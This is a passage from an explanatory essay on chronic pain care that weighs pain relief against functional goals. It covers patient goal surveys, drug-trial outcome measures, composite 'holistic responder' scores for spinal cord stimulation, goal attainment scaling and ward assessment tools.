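To justify replacing pain relief as the main goal, Ballantyne and Sullivan have to show that lower pain scores often fail to bring better lives. A single heavily sedated patient would prove that this can happen, but not that it happens often. Much of their evidence comes from opioids, which can sedate people and make them dependent. Even for opioids, the evidence is mixed. *Effects of Analgesics on Self-Reported Physical Function and Walking Ability* includes two 12-week trials of the opioid tramadol for knee osteoarthritis, and function improved more than with placebo in only one. A successful hip replacement, by contrast, usually relieves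 pain and gets the patient walking.

Supporters and opponents of function disagree most about the fourth premise. In the IASP essay, Ballantyne and Sullivan present it as a fact about what most patients want, which surveys can test. *Goal Setting for Pain Rehabilitation*, a guide from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), cites a study in which 90% of patients set at least one goal for physical activity or daily function. But these patients were in a course of therapy where they were asked to set such goals, so their answers don't show that they would rather be active than free of pain. Surveys also can't settle what a doctor owes a patient whose priorities differ from the majority's.

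In an extract from their 2023 book *The Right to Pain Relief and Other Deep Roots of the Opioid Epidemic*, published on KevinMD, Sullivan and Ballantyne argue that the need for treatment should depend on pain's effects, not on its intensity or cause. A teacher who rates her pain 8 but never misses a lesson would then need treatment less than a colleague who rates his 5 and can't leave the house. Some patients reject this outright, including PainScience's writer, who wants his pain to be less intense and says that would improve his quality of life.

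The two doctors agree at the start of their 2015 article that doctors should relieve pain when they can. They ask for several measures, rather than a different single number, and a proper conversation with the patient, because no set of scores can capture what the pain means to her. In the 2023 extract, they call the PEG an important improvement on the 0–10 rating and hope that more personal measures will follow.

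### Inside a multimodal programme

A prescription may be enough to lower a pain score, but disability usually has more causes than a drug can treat. A patient may have weak muscles, believe that bending will damage her spine, take pills that make her drowsy, live with a family that does everything for her, and have lost touch with her employer. Treatment aimed at function has to address all of these problems, which is why multimodal programmes need a team.

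A doctor looks for treatable disease and manages the drugs. A physiotherapist builds strength and stamina, an occupational therapist works on daily tasks and the demands of a job, and a psychologist helps with fear, low mood and unhelpful habits. Some programmes add a nurse or a careers adviser. The Institute of Medicine found that clinicians generally had more success when the patient, family and team agreed on the goals.

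The amount of treatment varies widely. *Multidisciplinary programme for rehabilitation of chronic low back pain* (Leung, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) reports on 14 weeks of weekly sessions in Hong Kong for people still off work after at least three months of ordinary treatment. *Recovering the capability to work among patients with chronic low Back pain* (Ibrahim, Weber and colleagues, 2019) follows patients after a four-week programme. Graded activity developed directly from Fordyce's quotas. *Is exposure in vivo cost-effective for chronic low back pain?* describes a version with about 25 one-hour sessions, two of which the psychologist used to teach relatives to encourage progress.

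A week in an intensive programme might include exercise every day, practice lifting or doing housework, relaxation training, a class on how pain works, an hour with the psychologist, a meeting with the family and a small planned cut in medication. A patient who attends once a week gets less of each and has to do most of the exercise at home.

To set a goal, the VA guide suggests first asking what the clinician would notice the patient doing once she had met it. "Getting my life back" is too vague to check, but whether she is "walking to the shops and back twice a week" has a clear yes-or-no answer. A patient who isn't 90% sure that she can reach a step within two weeks should, according to the guide, choose a smaller one.

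Suppose the trip to the shops and back takes 20 minutes, and she can walk for 12 before she wants to stop. Under Fordyce's 75% rule, her first quota is 9 minutes a day. If she adds a minute every second day, she will reach 20 minutes in just over three weeks. She marks each walk on a graph and writes down what she will do if something gets in the way, such as walking round the covered market if it rains. The team keeps the goal in her medical record, where all of them can see it, and reviews it with her at the next visit. They praise any attempt, and if she keeps missing the quota, they lower it to one she can complete.

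When her pain is worse, she first has to decide whether the symptom is new. Most of the behavioural programmes that the Institute of Medicine described taught patients and doctors to tell new symptoms from old ones, because staff might otherwise ignore a new illness or overlook a disease that exercise would worsen. If her leg has gone numb for the first time, she stops and a doctor examines her promptly. If it is the familiar ache, she reminds herself that pain does not necessarily mean harm, walks her usual number of minutes and takes her medicine at the usual time. She keeps to the same number of minutes on good days too, because an hour's walk could put her in bed the next day.

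## The case for keeping pain relief as the goal

A patient who has learned to walk her 20 minutes on bad days as well as good ones has reached her functional goal, even if walking hurts as much as before. People who want pain relief to remain the main goal would say her treatment hasn't yet dealt with the pain she sought help for.

A reasonable version of the goal is to bring pain down as far as is safe, ideally to a level the patient can live with. People who hold this view can accept that function matters and that pain may not fall to zero. Celeste Cooper, a nurse who lives with chronic pain, wrote in a blog post, *sensitivity irrelevant to chronic pain* (2015), that few if any patients expect complete relief, but they do expect to hurt less. In a New York study summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 663 primary care patients rated their pain and said whether they found it tolerable. Nobody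 who rated it from 1 to 3 called it intolerable.

### Why pain matters whatever the patient can do

Pain disrupts people's sleep, work and friendships, and a good measure of function would capture those effects. But the moral argument for relieving pain is that it is bad in itself, even when it doesn't stop someone from doing anything. A postman with a bad back might finish his round every day, sleep well and see his friends at weekends. He would obviously want a pill that took away his pain without side effects, even if it changed nothing else, yet the pill would be worthless to him if only function mattered. It would be cruel of a doctor to refuse it because he was already managing.

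Doctors accept symptom relief as a goal in the rest of medicine, where they treat itching and nausea without asking whether the patient will get more done. In *Drug prescription goals in primary care*, observers in 23 general practices recorded the doctor's main goal for each of 5,036 prescribed drugs. The goal was to relieve symptoms for 43.3% of the drugs and to improve functioning for 1.8%. The drugs were for every kind of condition, so the figures reveal little about pain in particular, but they do show that relief is a common goal. Active Citizenship Network's *Civic Survey on the Respect of Unnecessary Pain*, a European report, goes further and treats avoiding unnecessary pain as a patient's right.

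The postman example shows that relief is worth having, but not that it should come first. A different pill might leave a violinist's shoulder pain at 7 but let her play again, and she would want that one too. If a drug eases her pain but makes her too drowsy to drive, the moral argument doesn't settle whether she should take it.

Fordyce thought that pain like the postman's was not a problem from a clinician's point of view if nobody could readily fix it. That may be true of what a clinician can usefully do, but the pain is just as bad for the postman.

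Ballantyne and Sullivan's better reply is that suffering matters more than intensity. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. If pain is bad largely because people mind it, a treatment could do a lot of good without changing the pain score. In *Should Patients Learn to Live with Chronic Pain?*, Anson quotes the two doctors as writing that accepting pain and getting on with valued activities "may reduce suffering and disability without necessarily reducing pain intensity".

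Someone who favours relief can agree that a pain rating doesn't measure suffering and still want to know the rating, since for most people stronger pain is harder to bear. A function score doesn't measure suffering either, so a man who has gone back to work but dreads every shift would look like a success.

Many doctors object, more practically, that they can't deliver relief. One physician interviewed for *Decision support for chronic pain care* tells every patient that he can't get rid of all their pain but may be able to make them more functional. This is honest, and the limits of treatment are a good reason to promise less, but they are a weaker reason to give up on relief as a goal, because treatments change. Pain reprocessing therapy, a newer psychological treatment, aims to reduce the pain itself, and a clinic that recorded only function could not tell whether the therapy had worked.

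### Patients' replies to the 2015 article

Anson (2015) reports in *Controversy Grows over Journal Article on Pain Treatment* that Ballantyne and Sullivan's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* drew dozens of angry comments on the journal's website. Forest Tennant, a pain specialist in California, called on Ballantyne to resign her university post and asked why he had a medical degree if he wasn't supposed to treat pain intensity. Kerry Smith, a patient who had had 21 neurological operations and procedures, wrote that he took just enough opioid medication to be "coherent enough to love my wife".

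Smith's comment is about function as well as pain, because for him relief makes the rest of life possible. A reader of Cooper's blog made the same point by asking how someone in intense pain is supposed to get up, shower and reach the appointment. Cooper agreed that chronic pain needs a multimodal approach, but she wrote that patients already use ice packs, ointments and electrical stimulation, and put up with blisters from heating pads, because they want their pain to be less intense. She also asked whether everyone could afford the alternatives to drugs.

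These patients are making two claims. The first is the moral argument again, that relief matters for its own sake. The second is that patients need relief before they can do more. Studies can test the second claim, and Fordyce's early patients are evidence against it, at least as a general rule, because they became more active before anyone had relieved their pain.

Much of the anger was about opioids rather than pain scores. Ballantyne was president of Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, a campaign group, and was advising the CDC on its first opioid guideline. Pain News Network and a patients' charity surveyed more than 2,000 people with pain about the draft, and Anson reports that nine in ten expected it to make more people suffer than it helped. The respondents probably already followed the issue, so the result shows how strongly organised patients felt but may not represent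 patients in general. The argument resumed in 2017, when The Mighty's *People With Chronic Pain Respond to Doctors Advocating 'Pain Acceptance'* reported patients' reactions to a podcast featuring Ballantyne.

Some critics misread the article. Tennant said it called on doctors to stop treating both acute and chronic pain, but its argument was about chronic pain, and it began by saying that doctors should relieve pain when they can. It also recommended multimodal care, so it was not telling doctors to offer nothing. But the patients' fear had some basis, because a doctor who recommends acceptance while cutting a patient's prescription is doing something quite different from a psychologist who teaches acceptance to someone who has asked for help with it.

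### People who hurt but carry on

The postman is imaginary, but surveys find people somewhat like him. Von Korff and colleagues (2020), in *Graded chronic pain scale revised*, tested a short questionnaire on 2,021 adult members of two American health plans. It asks how often the person has had pain in the past three months and how often pain has limited their life or work, and then asks the three PEG questions. About 40.5% had chronic pain, which the questionnaire sorts into three grades:

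- **High-impact (15.0% of members):** pain limits the person's life or work on most days or every day.
- **Bothersome (10.1%):** moderate to severe pain with lower interference.
- **Mild (15.4%):** lower pain and lower interference.

The bothersome group includes about 200 people, or a quarter of those with chronic pain. A clinic that considered patients well once pain no longer limited their life or work on most days would consider this whole group well at their first visit. Yet they were worse off than people with mild chronic pain on six of ten measures, including psychological distress, beliefs about coping and their view of their own health.

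The group was larger in a later validation study, *Graded chronic pain scale revised* (2023), which put 23.3% of 794 US veterans in the bothersome grade. That was nearly half of those with chronic pain, though the figure is approximate because the shares for the three grades add up to slightly more than the study's total.

The bothersome grade doesn't exactly match the people the moral argument is about, however. According to *Defining chronic pain impact levels*, anyone who isn't in the high-impact grade counts as bothersome if their three PEG ratings add up to 12 or more, and as mild if the sum is lower. Two of those three questions are about interference. Here are three people whose pain limits them only on some days:

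| | Pain | Enjoyment | Activity | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Bothersome |
| Ben | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Mild |
| Carol | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | Bothersome |

Ben has the most pain, but it barely interferes with his life. He is most like the postman, yet his pain counts as mild. Carol's pain counts as bothersome mainly because it interferes with her life. The 10.1% therefore includes some people with fairly low pain and leaves out some with severe pain. The published percentages don't show how many people are like Ben.

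Carol's case also supports using function. The bothersome group reported more interference with their overall activities than the mild group did, so a fuller measure of function would identify some of them as needing help. If places in multimodal programmes are scarce, it makes sense to offer them first to the high-impact group, who were more disabled than the bothersome group on four of five measures. But giving that group priority doesn't make Ben well, and a clinic that judged him only by function would have no reason to offer him anything.

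### What patients say they want

*Goals of Chronic Pain Management* (Henry, Bell and colleagues, 2017) covers 87 visits to trainee doctors at two clinics in Sacramento, California. Straight after each visit, the patient and doctor separately ranked the same five goals: reducing the level of pain, lessening its effect on daily activities, lessening its effect on enjoyment of life, limiting side effects from medication, and finding the cause of the pain.

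Among the patients, 48% put reducing pain first and 22% put knowing the cause first. Doctors put daily activities first for 41% of patients and side effects first for 26%. They ranked pain reduction higher than the patient did in only 14% of visits.

The list split the effects of pain on life into two goals, activities and enjoyment, which might have divided the vote. But only 30% of patients chose neither pain relief nor the cause of their pain, so pain relief would still have been the most common choice if all of them had chosen the same one of those two goals.

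The choice of patients matters more. All of them had taken opioids daily for at least three months, rated their pain at 4 or above and expected to discuss better pain control or a change of medication. People who come to talk about pain control are likely to put pain first. The patients were also in poor health, with an average PEG score of 7.6, and 54% had a diagnosis of depression. Henry and colleagues suggest that patients may not easily distinguish the strength of their pain from its effects, or may think the pain has to ease before they can do more. If so, some of those who ranked pain first may have wanted relief mainly to function better.

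Disagreement about goals had no detectable effect on how patients rated the visit or how difficult doctors found it. But most patients gave ratings close to the maximum, so an effect on their experience would have been hard to detect.

In a broader survey, *Identifying goals in patients with chronic pain*, Goudman and colleagues (2021) asked people recruited through patient organisations in six European countries to describe and rank their own most important goals. Pain reduction appeared on 91% of lists, family and social activities on 73%, and household tasks on 68%. Pain reduction was the top goal for 56%, better sleep for 12%, and family or social activities for 11%. Only 487 of the 1,494 people approached completed the survey, and members of patient organisations may differ from other patients. Even so, these patients, who could write down any goal, gave much the same answer as Henry's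 patients, who had to choose from five.

Patients also seem to want more relief than researchers count as success. In 2005, Robinson and colleagues asked patients how much improvement they would call a success. The patients wanted a larger improvement than the one pain researchers had been using, according to Conquer Chiari's summary for patients, *Patients Define Success* (2005). The same patients didn't expect treatment to succeed in reducing interference with their daily activities. A doctor who proposes function as the more realistic goal may therefore find that the patient doubts that goal too.

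Patients' answers about what they want from treatment depend on how they are asked. In *Improving patient-provider communication about chronic pain*, 16 patients produced 37 goals and rated how important each was when choosing a treatment. "To be able to do more with less pain" scored 9.79 out of 10, but the rating doesn't show whether doing more or having less pain mattered more. Goals about physical activity and stamina ranked as the most important group, but this goal, which includes pain relief, tied for first place within it.

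Asking people to rate goals rather than rank them also hides disagreement, because they can call every goal important. In a 2025 British survey about chronic low back pain, *Perception gaps between healthcare professionals and people with CLBP*, 94% of 32 GPs considered better function important and 81% considered pain reduction important. Among 53 physiotherapists, 85% considered better function important and 91% considered pain reduction important. Most of these clinicians still considered pain relief important, but the survey can't show which goal they would put first.

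Fierce Healthcare's *At pain clinic, treatment expectations of patients and physicians focus on relief* reports that 74% of patients and 70% of doctors at one pain clinic said pain relief would be a satisfactory outcome. The clinic had almost none of the gap that Henry's team found in primary care, perhaps because pain specialists have more ways to reduce pain or because patients go to them for pain relief.

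Supporters of treating by function also have evidence. In an American survey by patient groups (Breslin, Coleman and colleagues, 2019, in *Chronic Pain Assessment*), about 1,500 people reported which topics clinicians raised and which they wanted them to raise. Clinicians asked for a pain rating slightly more often than patients wished, and asked about function and quality of life much less often. Half the respondents had complex regional pain syndrome, an uncommon and often severe condition, and a company that makes pain drugs paid for the project. The survey also asked what patients want to discuss, which may differ from what they want treatment to achieve, since someone tired of rating their pain might still want it reduced.

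Another survey of people with pain, *Identifying important outcome domains for chronic pain clinical trials*, began with focus groups, whose members named 19 aspects of life where improvement would matter to them in judging a treatment. VA's *Goal Setting for Pain Rehab* cites a 2008 survey to support paying more attention to function and wellbeing. It also warns that patients who make pain reduction their only goal risk frustration, depression and withdrawal from care. That is a good argument against having only one goal, but most patients in the European survey wanted relief along with many other things, which suggests that few have only one goal.

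When patients rank treatment goals themselves, they usually put pain relief first. Clinicians interviewed for *Beyond Average* mostly said that function is what patients ultimately value, and patients may want relief so that they can function.

### Why drug trials still measure intensity

Pain ratings began as a way to test drugs. Breslin and colleagues recount that in 1948 the English physician Kenneth Keele devised a scale from 0 (no pain) to 4 (complete pain). Patients rated their pain at regular intervals after a dose, and researchers could compare the resulting chart with the chart for a placebo.

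The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still relies on pain intensity in its September 2025 draft guidance on non-opioid drugs for chronic pain. This is reasonable because a company that wants to sell a painkiller has to show that it relieves pain, and a rating measures that more directly than a walking test does. Function also depends on fitness, work and family, which a pill can't change and may take longer to improve than a trial lasts.

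In January 2025, the FDA approved suzetrigine, a non-opioid that blocks a sodium channel in pain-sensing nerves, for moderate to severe acute pain. In the two main trials, patients rated their pain repeatedly for 48 hours after a tummy tuck or bunion operation, and the main result combined the reductions in their ratings over that period. Judging the drug by how active patients were would have made little sense, because people are supposed to rest after an operation.

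In a smaller trial in people with sciatica, pain fell by about two points on both suzetrigine and placebo. A clinic that gave the same patients the drug and compared only their scores before and after, without a placebo group, would have thought the drug worked.

Supporters of function needn't object to regulators using pain ratings in drug trials. A trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or the placebo, so hope, natural recovery and reluctance to disappoint the doctor affect both groups' ratings about equally. A doctor treating one patient has no comparison group, so a rating that works well for testing drugs can still be a poor target in a clinic. The regulators' approach has also had failures. Opioids looked good on pain ratings in trials that lasted only a few weeks, but that is at least as much an argument for longer trials as for a different outcome measure.

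### Cancer, sickle cell disease and the end of life

In sickle cell disease, misshapen red blood cells can block small blood vessels and cause sudden attacks of severe pain. During an attack, a patient needs fast relief, and it makes no sense to judge her treatment by whether she can do housework. Many patients also have chronic pain between attacks, when a goal such as staying at school may be useful alongside relief.

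Cancer pain varies in a similar way. A woman whose tumour is pressing on her spine needs relief now, while someone who finished treatment five years ago may have pain much like other chronic pain. *Identification of high-impact chronic pain among cancer survivors* (2026) classified 61% of 270 people on a residential rehabilitation course as having high-impact chronic pain. The share among all survivors is probably lower, because people go on such courses when they need help. Still, the study shows that cancer survivors can have serious limitations that a clinic would miss if it asked only how much they hurt.

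Ballantyne and Sullivan accept pain relief as the main goal at the end of life, but not for people who may live for decades. Defenders of relief can fairly reply that pain rated 8 out of 10 is no less bad for a woman with thirty years to live than for one with a month, and that she will have it for much longer. The reason for treating the two women differently must lie in the treatment, since thirty years of opioids carry risks that hardly matter to someone who is dying. If a drug could safely lower the first woman's pain for thirty years, her doctor would have as much reason to offer it as a hospice would.

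Even in a hospice, pain relief may not be the only goal. A dying man may accept more pain to stay awake enough to talk to his children.

### Who benefits from functional goals

When a patient goes back to work in as much pain as before, her employer gets a worker back and her insurer stops paying benefits. Neither gains anything if her pain eases but she stays at home, even though she is much better off. Critics therefore suspect that function appeals to the people who pay for care partly because it saves them money. *Investigating Functional Impairment in Chronic Low Back Pain*, based on interviews with specialists and patients, gives this suspicion some support by linking functional recovery to "social cost" and calling it worrying that some patients don't see recovery of function as a primary goal. Doctors may want to discuss a patient's preference for hurting less over doing more, but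 that preference isn't obviously a mistake.

Many patients also can't use work as a goal. Only 13% of the patients in Henry's study had a job, while 34% were retired and 52% described themselves as disabled or unable to work.

A related objection is that function scores measure disabled people against what non-disabled people do. A wheelchair user who gets everywhere she wants to go would fail a walking test. A man who lies down for an hour at noon so that he can cook in the evening would tick the Roland questionnaire's statement about lying down to rest more often. In both cases, a sensible way of living with a disability counts as a failure.

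Supporters of functional goals can answer both objections by letting the patient choose the goal. Playing cards with a grandson from a wheelchair is as good a goal as working or walking. A physician interviewed for *Decision support for chronic pain care* wanted goals of this kind, based on what would motivate the patient and agreed before the first opioid prescription, but he said that the conversation "never happened". Many patients who are free to choose any goal will also choose less pain.

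## The case for several measures and the patient's own goals

A patient may want both less pain and a normal week at work, and a clinic that tracks only one of these will judge her progress poorly. Supporters of the third position agree on using several measures, but they disagree about whether to combine the results into one overall judgment and who should choose what to measure.

### Six domains for trials

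Researchers who test pain treatments had a common list of outcomes well before most clinics did. It came from the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials (IMMPACT), which brings together academics, regulators, drug companies and patient advocates. In 2003 it recommended six core domains for trials in chronic pain:

- pain, mainly the 0–10 rating, plus any extra painkillers the patient takes
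- physical functioning, often measured with the BPI's interference questions
- emotional functioning, measured with a questionnaire on depression or mood
- the patient's own overall rating of improvement and satisfaction
- symptoms and side effects
- what happened to everyone who enrolled, including who dropped out and why

Side effects and dropouts matter because a drug can lower the average pain score of the people who stay in a trial while nausea drives others out. The patient's overall rating is usually a single question with answers from "very much improved" to "very much worse". According to Langford, Mark, France and colleagues (2024), in *Use of patient-reported global assessment measures in clinical trials*, regulators and pain researchers recommend using it to help interpret the other scores. If pain falls by 1.5 points, for example, the overall ratings give some idea of whether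 patients thought the change worth having.

A trial can measure all six domains and still be judged a success or failure on only one, which in pain research is usually intensity. Levy, Mekhail and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Treatment Response*, call this reductionist. They cite a study of people with chronic pain in which intensity did not independently predict quality of life. The study suggests that a researcher who knows only the intensity will miss a lot, though intensity could still matter, since severe pain may harm people's lives mainly by disrupting their sleep and mood.

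Some specialist clinics also use a standard set of measures in daily practice. The review *Core Outcome Sets and Multidimensional Assessment Tools for Harmonizing Outcome Measure* describes one, the German Pain Questionnaire. It covers the site, course, quality and intensity of the pain, what the patient thinks is causing it, how disabling it is, wellbeing, anxiety, depression, stress, other illnesses and past treatment. A family doctor with two or three minutes to discuss pain could cover very little of this.

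### Combining several scores into one verdict

A clinic that has five scores for a patient needs a way to decide whether she is better. One way is to use a composite outcome, which *Composite outcomes for pain clinical trials* (Gewandter, McDermott and colleagues, 2021) defines as two or more constructs combined into a single measure.

Levy's panel designed its composite for spinal cord stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the spinal cord. The composite covers five domains: pain intensity, physical function, mood, sleep and quality of life. The clinician first compares the patient's scores with population norms to identify impaired domains, because someone who already sleeps well can't show better sleep. After treatment, the clinician checks whether each impaired domain has improved by the smallest difference that matters to patients. A patient who improves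 enough in every impaired domain is a "holistic responder". One who improves enough in four out of five is a "multimodal responder", a term unrelated to multimodal care.

Below are three invented patients, each before and after treatment. The thresholds, except the one for the PEG, come from a list by Levy and colleagues.

| | Dina | Edward | Farah | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, 0–10 | 8 → 5 | 7 → 6 | 7 → 4 | 30% |
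| PEG, 0–10 | 7.3 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 4.7 | 6.0 → 4.7 | 30% |
| Function (Oswestry, %) | 44 → 40 | 46 → 30 | 36 → 24 | 10 points |
| Sleep (Pittsburgh index) | 12 → 11 | 11 → 7 | 5 → 5 (normal) | 3 points |
| Mood (Profile of Mood States) | 30 → 26 | 34 → 20 | 12 → 12 (normal) | 10 points |
| Quality of life (EQ-5D) | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.074 |

On the EQ-5D a higher score is better, and on all the others a lower one is. Four possible rules give these verdicts:

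| Does the patient count as a responder? | Dina | Edward | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% less pain | Yes | No | Yes |
| 30% lower PEG | No | Yes | No |
| Any one impaired domain improves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All impaired domains improve | No | No | Yes |

Dina hurts less, but her life has hardly changed. Edward sleeps, moves and feels much better, though his pain is nearly as strong as before. Farah began with fewer problems and has improved on all of them, but she counts as a failure under the PEG rule because her interference ratings barely changed. A clinic that had treated only these three could report a success rate of 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on the rule.

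The "any one" rule is too easy to satisfy. If each of five independent scores had a 20% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, 67% of untreated patients would improve on at least one. Real scores tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%. Under the "all" rule, luck hardly matters, but patients with more problems must improve in more domains. If treatment gives each domain an independent 60% chance of improving, a patient with two impaired domains has a 36% chance of success and one with five has an 8% chance. A clinic that takes the most complicated cases would therefore appear less effective, even if its treatment were as good as any other clinic's.

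The choice of norms also causes odd results. In the panel's example, pain counts as impaired only at 60 or above on a 100-point scale, unless the trial sets another limit. Someone who starts at 50 could therefore become a holistic responder without any pain relief. The Oswestry norm is about 10%, and the improvement needed is 10 points, so a patient who starts just over the norm at 12% has to get down to 2%. Levy and colleagues anticipate some of these problems and want researchers to repeat the analysis with other plausible thresholds and watch for patients whose normal scores become abnormal during treatment.

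They leave out side effects, though, which are on IMMPACT's list and matter a good deal when the treatment is an operation. A composite score can include side effects. *Following Evidence-Based Recommendations for Perioperative Pain Management after Cesarean Section* averages patients' answers on pain intensity, interference and side effects into one score, but also reports each item separately because the average doesn't correspond to any of them.

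The panel's financial ties are a reason for some caution. One member works for Saluda Medical, which makes a "closed-loop" stimulator that measures how the nerves respond and adjusts each pulse. Most of the others have received fees, research funding or shares from device companies. The panel says that judging a holistic response should include physiological confirmation that the stimulation is working, and in its table of device types, only the closed-loop one measures this. In a trial against stimulators without the feedback, the share of patients who improved in all their impaired domains was 22 percentage points higher with the closed-loop device, with a margin of error from 6 to 38 points. That is a real result on a demanding test, but people with an interest in the device helped design the test.

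Later versions of the composite use an average instead of a yes or no. *ECAP-Controlled Closed-Loop Spinal Cord Stimulation for Chronic Nonsurgical Refractory Back Pain* separates the breadth of a response (how many domains improved enough) from its depth (how many times over each one cleared its threshold). *Validation of a holistic composite outcome measure* (Taylor, Neville and colleagues, 2024) adds up the thresholds a patient has cleared and divides by the number of domains that were impaired at the start. If only whole thresholds count, Edward clears five across five impaired domains, because his quality of life improved by twice the amount needed, so he averages 1.0. Farah clears three across three and also averages 1.0. Edward gets credit under the average that he didn't get under the "all" rule, but the average doesn't show that he is still in pain.

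*Gradation of Clinical Holistic Response as New Composite Outcome* describes one of the rival composites, which grades the degree of response and has its own threshold for a change that matters. If each research group builds its own composite, their success rates won't be comparable, and comparability was the main reason for agreeing on common outcomes.

### Who chooses what counts

In a 2025 letter replying to Taylor's paper, Annick De Paepe and colleagues called the composite a "significant advance" but objected that standard questionnaires such as the EQ-5D use the same questions for everyone and so miss much of what matters to the individual. They also wanted patients to have more say in what counts as a meaningful change.

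The composite's developers largely accepted the criticism. They wrote that they had validated the composite on groups, which didn't show whether each question was relevant to a particular person. But they defended standard questionnaires because without them nobody can compare one study or population with another. They liked the principle of letting patients select their own domains, but thought it hard to do, especially in a trial. They suggested that patients in a clinic could use the tool to identify the domains that matter most to them.

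The two sides mean different things by "personalised". The developers adjust for what is wrong with the patient, and De Paepe's group also wants to adjust for what the patient cares about. A violinist with a bad shoulder might sleep badly but not mind much as long as she can play. The composite would give her sleep as much weight as her function, and none of its five questionnaires would show whether she had returned to the orchestra.

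The developers' worry about comparing results applies most when the results come from different trials. Within a single randomised trial, patients in both groups could choose their own questions and the comparison would still be fair, as long as they chose before anyone knew which treatment they would get.

A compromise is to let patients choose their own questions from a standard set. In a study reported by Physician's Weekly, people with pain looked through the PROMIS bank of questions on pain interference and picked the four most relevant to their quality of life. Only one question, on enjoyment of life, was chosen by as many as half of them. This gives some support to the PEG's developers, who chose the same topic, but patients agreed on little else. When participants chose again in a second survey, their selections matched at least moderately well for 32 of the 35 questions, so most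 were not picking at random. Scores on the chosen questions were related to pain intensity and physical function in much the same way as scores on the ordinary questionnaire. About 59% preferred choosing their own questions.

In *Moving beyond pain intensity as the primary outcome measure*, Bova, De Paepe and colleagues (2025) recommend that everyone use core sets of outcomes, chosen with the help of people who live with pain, and that research and clinics use the same questionnaires. They also suggest considering questionnaires tailored to the individual. Combining shared and individual measures seems the most workable arrangement, as long as patients don't have too many questions to finish.

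### Goal attainment scaling

Patients can go further and write the outcomes themselves. With goal attainment scaling, people who want entirely different things still receive scores on the same scale. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman devised it in the 1960s to evaluate mental health services, and rehabilitation teams later adopted it. Before treatment starts, the patient and clinician describe five possible results for each goal. For a woman who wants to walk to the shops, they might be these:

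| Score | Result | Trips to the shops on foot |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Much worse than expected | None |
| −1 | Worse than expected | One a week |
| 0 | As expected | Two a week |
| +1 | Better than expected | Three a week |
| +2 | Much better than expected | Four or more a week |

At the end, the clinician scores each goal and combines the scores:

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1−ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the score on a goal, w is the weight the patient gives it, and ρ is the correlation the team assumes between goals, usually 0.3. If the team predicts well, scores on each goal will average 0 across many patients, with a standard deviation of about 1. The bottom of the fraction is then the standard deviation of the weighted sum. It includes ρ because goals that succeed or fail together make the sum vary more. T therefore has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, regardless of which goals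 the patient sets or how many.

Suppose the woman has three equally weighted goals and makes three trips a week (+1), cooks more often than expected (+1) and sees her friends as often as expected (0). The weighted sum is 2, and the bottom of the fraction is √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = √4.8, or about 2.19. Her score is 50 + 20/2.19, or about 59. If she gave walking double weight because it mattered most to her, she would score exactly 60.

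An obvious weakness of the method is that easier goals produce higher scores. If the team had set every goal one level easier, so that one trip a week was the expected result, the woman would have scored +2, +2 and +1 without doing anything more. The sum would be 5 and her T-score about 73, which is more than two standard deviations above the expected result instead of slightly under one.

This can happen without anyone cheating. The VA guide's 90% rule is good advice for someone who needs an early success. But goals set to build confidence are a poor measure of progress, because a T-score of 50 means "as expected" only if patients fall short of their goals about as often as they exceed them.

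Rehabilitation teams have tried several remedies:

- A team can check its average. If hundreds of patients average 60, their goals were probably too easy, although unusually good treatment would produce the same figure.
- A colleague who isn't treating the patient can review the goals beforehand and score the results afterwards. This should catch trivial goals, but the colleague knows less about what the patient can manage.
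- Some teams multiply each goal's weight by its difficulty. This changes the balance between one patient's goals, but it does nothing if all of them are equally easy. Halving every weight halves the top and the bottom of the fraction, so T stays the same.
- The clinic can use a standard questionnaire alongside. A T-score of 73 with no change on the Oswestry index deserves a second look, though the questionnaire may simply not cover what the patient wanted to do.

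In a randomised trial, the team can also set the goals before anyone knows who will get which treatment. Easy goals then raise both groups' scores about equally. This is the best remedy for the problem, but an ordinary clinic has no second group to compare against. Even in a trial, very easy goals would put so many people at the top score of +2 that the results could not show whether one treatment was better.

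The VA guide cites a study of psychological therapy in which patients who accomplished their goals also tended to have meaningful improvements in pain interference, pain intensity and depression. People whose pain had eased may have found their goals easier to reach, so the study doesn't show that the goals caused the other improvements. A clinician talking to one patient will probably find the written goal levels more useful than the T-score, because saying "You hoped for two trips a week and you're making three" requires no formula.

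### Asking whether the pain is tolerable

A composite score uses a formula to combine sleep, mood and pain. A clinician can instead let the patient weigh these herself by asking if her pain is tolerable. In the New York study, primary care patients answered this question before rating their pain from 0 to 10. According to NEJM Clinician, the patients had prescriptions for painkillers or a diagnosis of chronic pain, usually osteoarthritis or back pain, and researchers excluded anyone who rated their pain 0.

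Nobody who rated their pain from 1 to 3 called it intolerable, so a doctor who raises a drug dose to get such a patient from 3 to 0 may be adding risk to treat pain the patient can live with. Asking whether the pain is tolerable could also separate two people who both report a 6, one coping and the other desperate.

However, a yes or no is too crude to track progress. A patient whose pain falls from 9 to 6 might answer "no" both times, although she is much better off. A patient may also call her pain tolerable because she has given up expecting help. The postman who finishes his round in pain would presumably call his pain tolerable but still want it gone. So the question works well for deciding how urgently someone needs more relief, but less well for deciding when to stop offering it.

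### Hospital tools that replace or supplement the number

Nurses on a ward can't hand out five questionnaires every few hours. Several short tools give them more than a bare number.

The Clinically Aligned Pain Assessment, developed at the University of Utah, replaces the 0–10 question with a conversation. The nurse asks how the patient is doing and then records the answers under five headings:

| Heading | Range of answers |
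|---|---|
| Comfort | From intolerable to negligible pain |
| Change in pain | Getting worse, about the same or getting better |
| Pain control | From inadequate to fully effective |
| Functioning | From unable to do anything because of pain to able to do everything needed |
| Sleep | From awake with pain most of the night to normal sleep |

A patient might say that her pain is tolerable but getting worse, and that it kept her up all night. A nurse can act on each part of that answer. But the nurse has to choose the category, and two nurses who hear the same story may choose different categories.

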